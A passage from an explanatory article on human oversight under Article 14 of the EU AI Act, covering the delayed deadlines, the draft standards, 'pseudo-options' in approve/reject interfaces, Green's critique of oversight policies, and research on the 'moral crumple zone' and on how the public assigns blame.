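A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the double check disproportionate.

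Only the people an organisation assigns to oversight must have the abilities on the list. If the Act applied to the bank system that the loan consultants could not disregard or override, the bank might comply by giving someone in another office a working override. The consultants who deal with customers would have no more influence than before.

### A duty that does not apply yet

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

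One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so a standard on oversight could matter more to designers than the general wording of Article 14. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

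The standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which suggests that these are meant as three different abilities. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time.

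The public may have little further say in the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible for them, announced a temporary procedure that lets them skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome, in which case they would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

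Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but the Commission has not yet published its own guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules just by hiring someone to approve the system's outputs.

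### Would approving or rejecting one action be enough?

Read literally, Article 14 might allow an interface that offers one action to approve or reject. The article lists "disregard, override or reverse" as alternatives, and rejecting a proposal is a way of disregarding it. Faas and colleagues give this reading some support when they write that limiting people to approving or ignoring recommendations "might align" with requirements such as those in the AI Act, although it may suit only certain kinds of oversight.

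But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and how to reduce it, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A broken stop button gives her no causal power, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Faas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, conclude that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act.

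An option can be real even if it is unattractive. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a worker could halt a whole production line by pressing a stop button for fun. That would be foolish, but the button would work. Similarly, a "reject" button that is costly or inconvenient to use isn't a pseudo-choice if it prevents harm when the machine is wrong.

Whether approve and reject buttons are enough therefore depends on what happens after someone rejects a bad proposal. Suppose software recommends refusing a loan, and the applicant gets the loan if the overseer rejects that recommendation. The two buttons then cover both possible answers, and a third would add nothing. Sterz and colleagues similarly suggest that, for an AI that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the overseer can overwrite or disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

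With only one live button on the drone interface, by contrast, an operator who rejected a bad manoeuvre would have no better one to choose and no way to bring the drone to a safe halt. That would be hard to reconcile with the last item on the list, however a court reads the word "disregard". Aviation rules may cover a real delivery drone instead of Article 14, but the same problem arises with any machine that can't safely stop halfway through a task.

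Giving an operator a second action wouldn't necessarily make oversight effective. Faas and colleagues write that oversight would become ineffective if an AI left people one suitable and one unsuitable action, which is what their own two-action menus offered in the first nine rounds. Participants with those menus still felt more responsible than participants with one action, so feeling responsible is poor evidence that an interface allows effective oversight.

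Lawyers can't cite a judgment on Article 14 to settle the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Giving operators many options may not produce good oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of which were passed or proposed laws. Green argues that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably correct an algorithm. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse because they make flawed systems seem safe to use.

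The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, and their three main requirements closely resemble the list in Article 14. People must be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green has an objection to each:

- Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to inflated detention rates.
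- Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.
- Automation bias persisted in studies where people had received training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

The last finding is a particular problem for Article 14 because the article requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and someone who knows about the bias can still have it.

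*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016) shows how oversight can legitimise a doubtful system. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them. But if the scores do change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias remain. Green thinks that, given these worries, the court should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

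Oversight rules can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible. Police work is one of the areas where European law can waive the requirement for two people to confirm a match.

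Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval.

### How well the criticism holds up

Sterz and colleagues regard the research as mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and experiments in which people made more accurate decisions when software narrowed their choices to a few likely answers. A later experiment, the wildfire game, further supports them, since people with narrowed menus did slightly better than the AI agent alone. But the experiment's designers used thousands of games to find the best menu, and few employers will do that.

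Other recent results favour Green. In the firefighting experiment, participants took back only about a quarter of the decisions that the researchers thought they should, so a right to intervene may achieve little alone. These studies are compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency has to test its own staff to find out whether they catch errors.

The AI Act avoids part of the criticism because it treats oversight as a safeguard mainly for risks that persist despite its other requirements. A human overseer is not supposed to make up for a badly built system. However, Article 14 itself doesn't require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could partly fill this gap, depending on how demanding the final version is.

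### The moral crumple zone

The Detroit officers resemble what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

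One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Misled by this and other readings, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

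The operators had working controls and used them in ways that made the accident worse. But they didn't know that the valve was open, partly because of the control room's design. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the operators' actions, but also their training, their procedures and the control room, so blaming only "operator error" overlooks the people responsible for those.

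Not every operator who gets blamed is a moral crumple zone. One who had good information and enough time but ignored an obvious warning may deserve the blame. We need to know what an operator could see and do before we apply the term to her.

### Whom outsiders blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes two online experiments on how the public judges such cases. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

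The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three roles for the human: authorising decisions ("in the loop"), being able to intervene when necessary ("on the loop"), and having no control once the hospital had deployed the system ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the AI were effectively the same in all three. Ratings of the nurse were nearly the same in the first two but very different in the third, presumably because people blame a nurse less when she has no part in the decision.

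A nurse who can only step in therefore seems to attract about as much blame as one who has to authorise every decision. This fits Douer and Meyer's calculation that a rational overseer has the same influence whether she approves a weapon's actions or can veto them. But in practice, a nurse who only monitors a system may have far less time to notice a mistake.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the two conditions of tracking and tracing. When it did not meet them, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but ratings of the nurse's responsibility did not change significantly. The researchers describe this as blame shifting up the chain of decision-making, though people don't seem to have blamed the nurse any less.

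The design failures accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The researchers call the effect pronounced, but it is small by the usual rule of thumb. In the first experiment, whether the nurse was in or out of the loop changed her ratings by at least 1.39 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to about a third of the variation (1.39² / (1.39² + 4) = 0.33). Being close to the operation therefore affected judgments of the nurse far more than bad design affected judgments of her superiors.

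These results come from 780 people who read short descriptions of one kind of accident. The researchers said their conference talk would cover further scenarios and forms of control, with 3,700 participants in total, but the abstract contains no results for these additions.

### Feeling blameless and getting the blame

Drone operators with only one working button felt much less responsible for the final crash than those with a choice. Outsiders, however, may pay more attention to a person's position than to the options she had. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse a screen whose only working button confirms the software's decision. She presses it and the patient dies. She may feel that she decided nothing, while the patient's family learns that a nurse confirmed the decision and holds her responsible.

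No experiment has measured both sides of this mismatch in the same case. Nobody asked outsiders to judge the drone operators, and the hospital experiments did not vary how many actions the nurse could choose from. Outsiders might be more lenient if they saw the grey buttons. Researchers could test this by showing one group the operator's screen and another only the log entry "approved by operator".

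Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave its output alone if they think they can't justify the change. An overseer might approve a recommendation she doubts because following the system seems easier to defend. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, only her approval will be on record.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, and her oversight was not effective. An employer that used her approval as proof of oversight could not consistently blame her for the harm while accepting that she had no means of stopping it. The researchers caution that their definition of responsibility is not a model for the law, so a morally blameless overseer could still face legal consequences.
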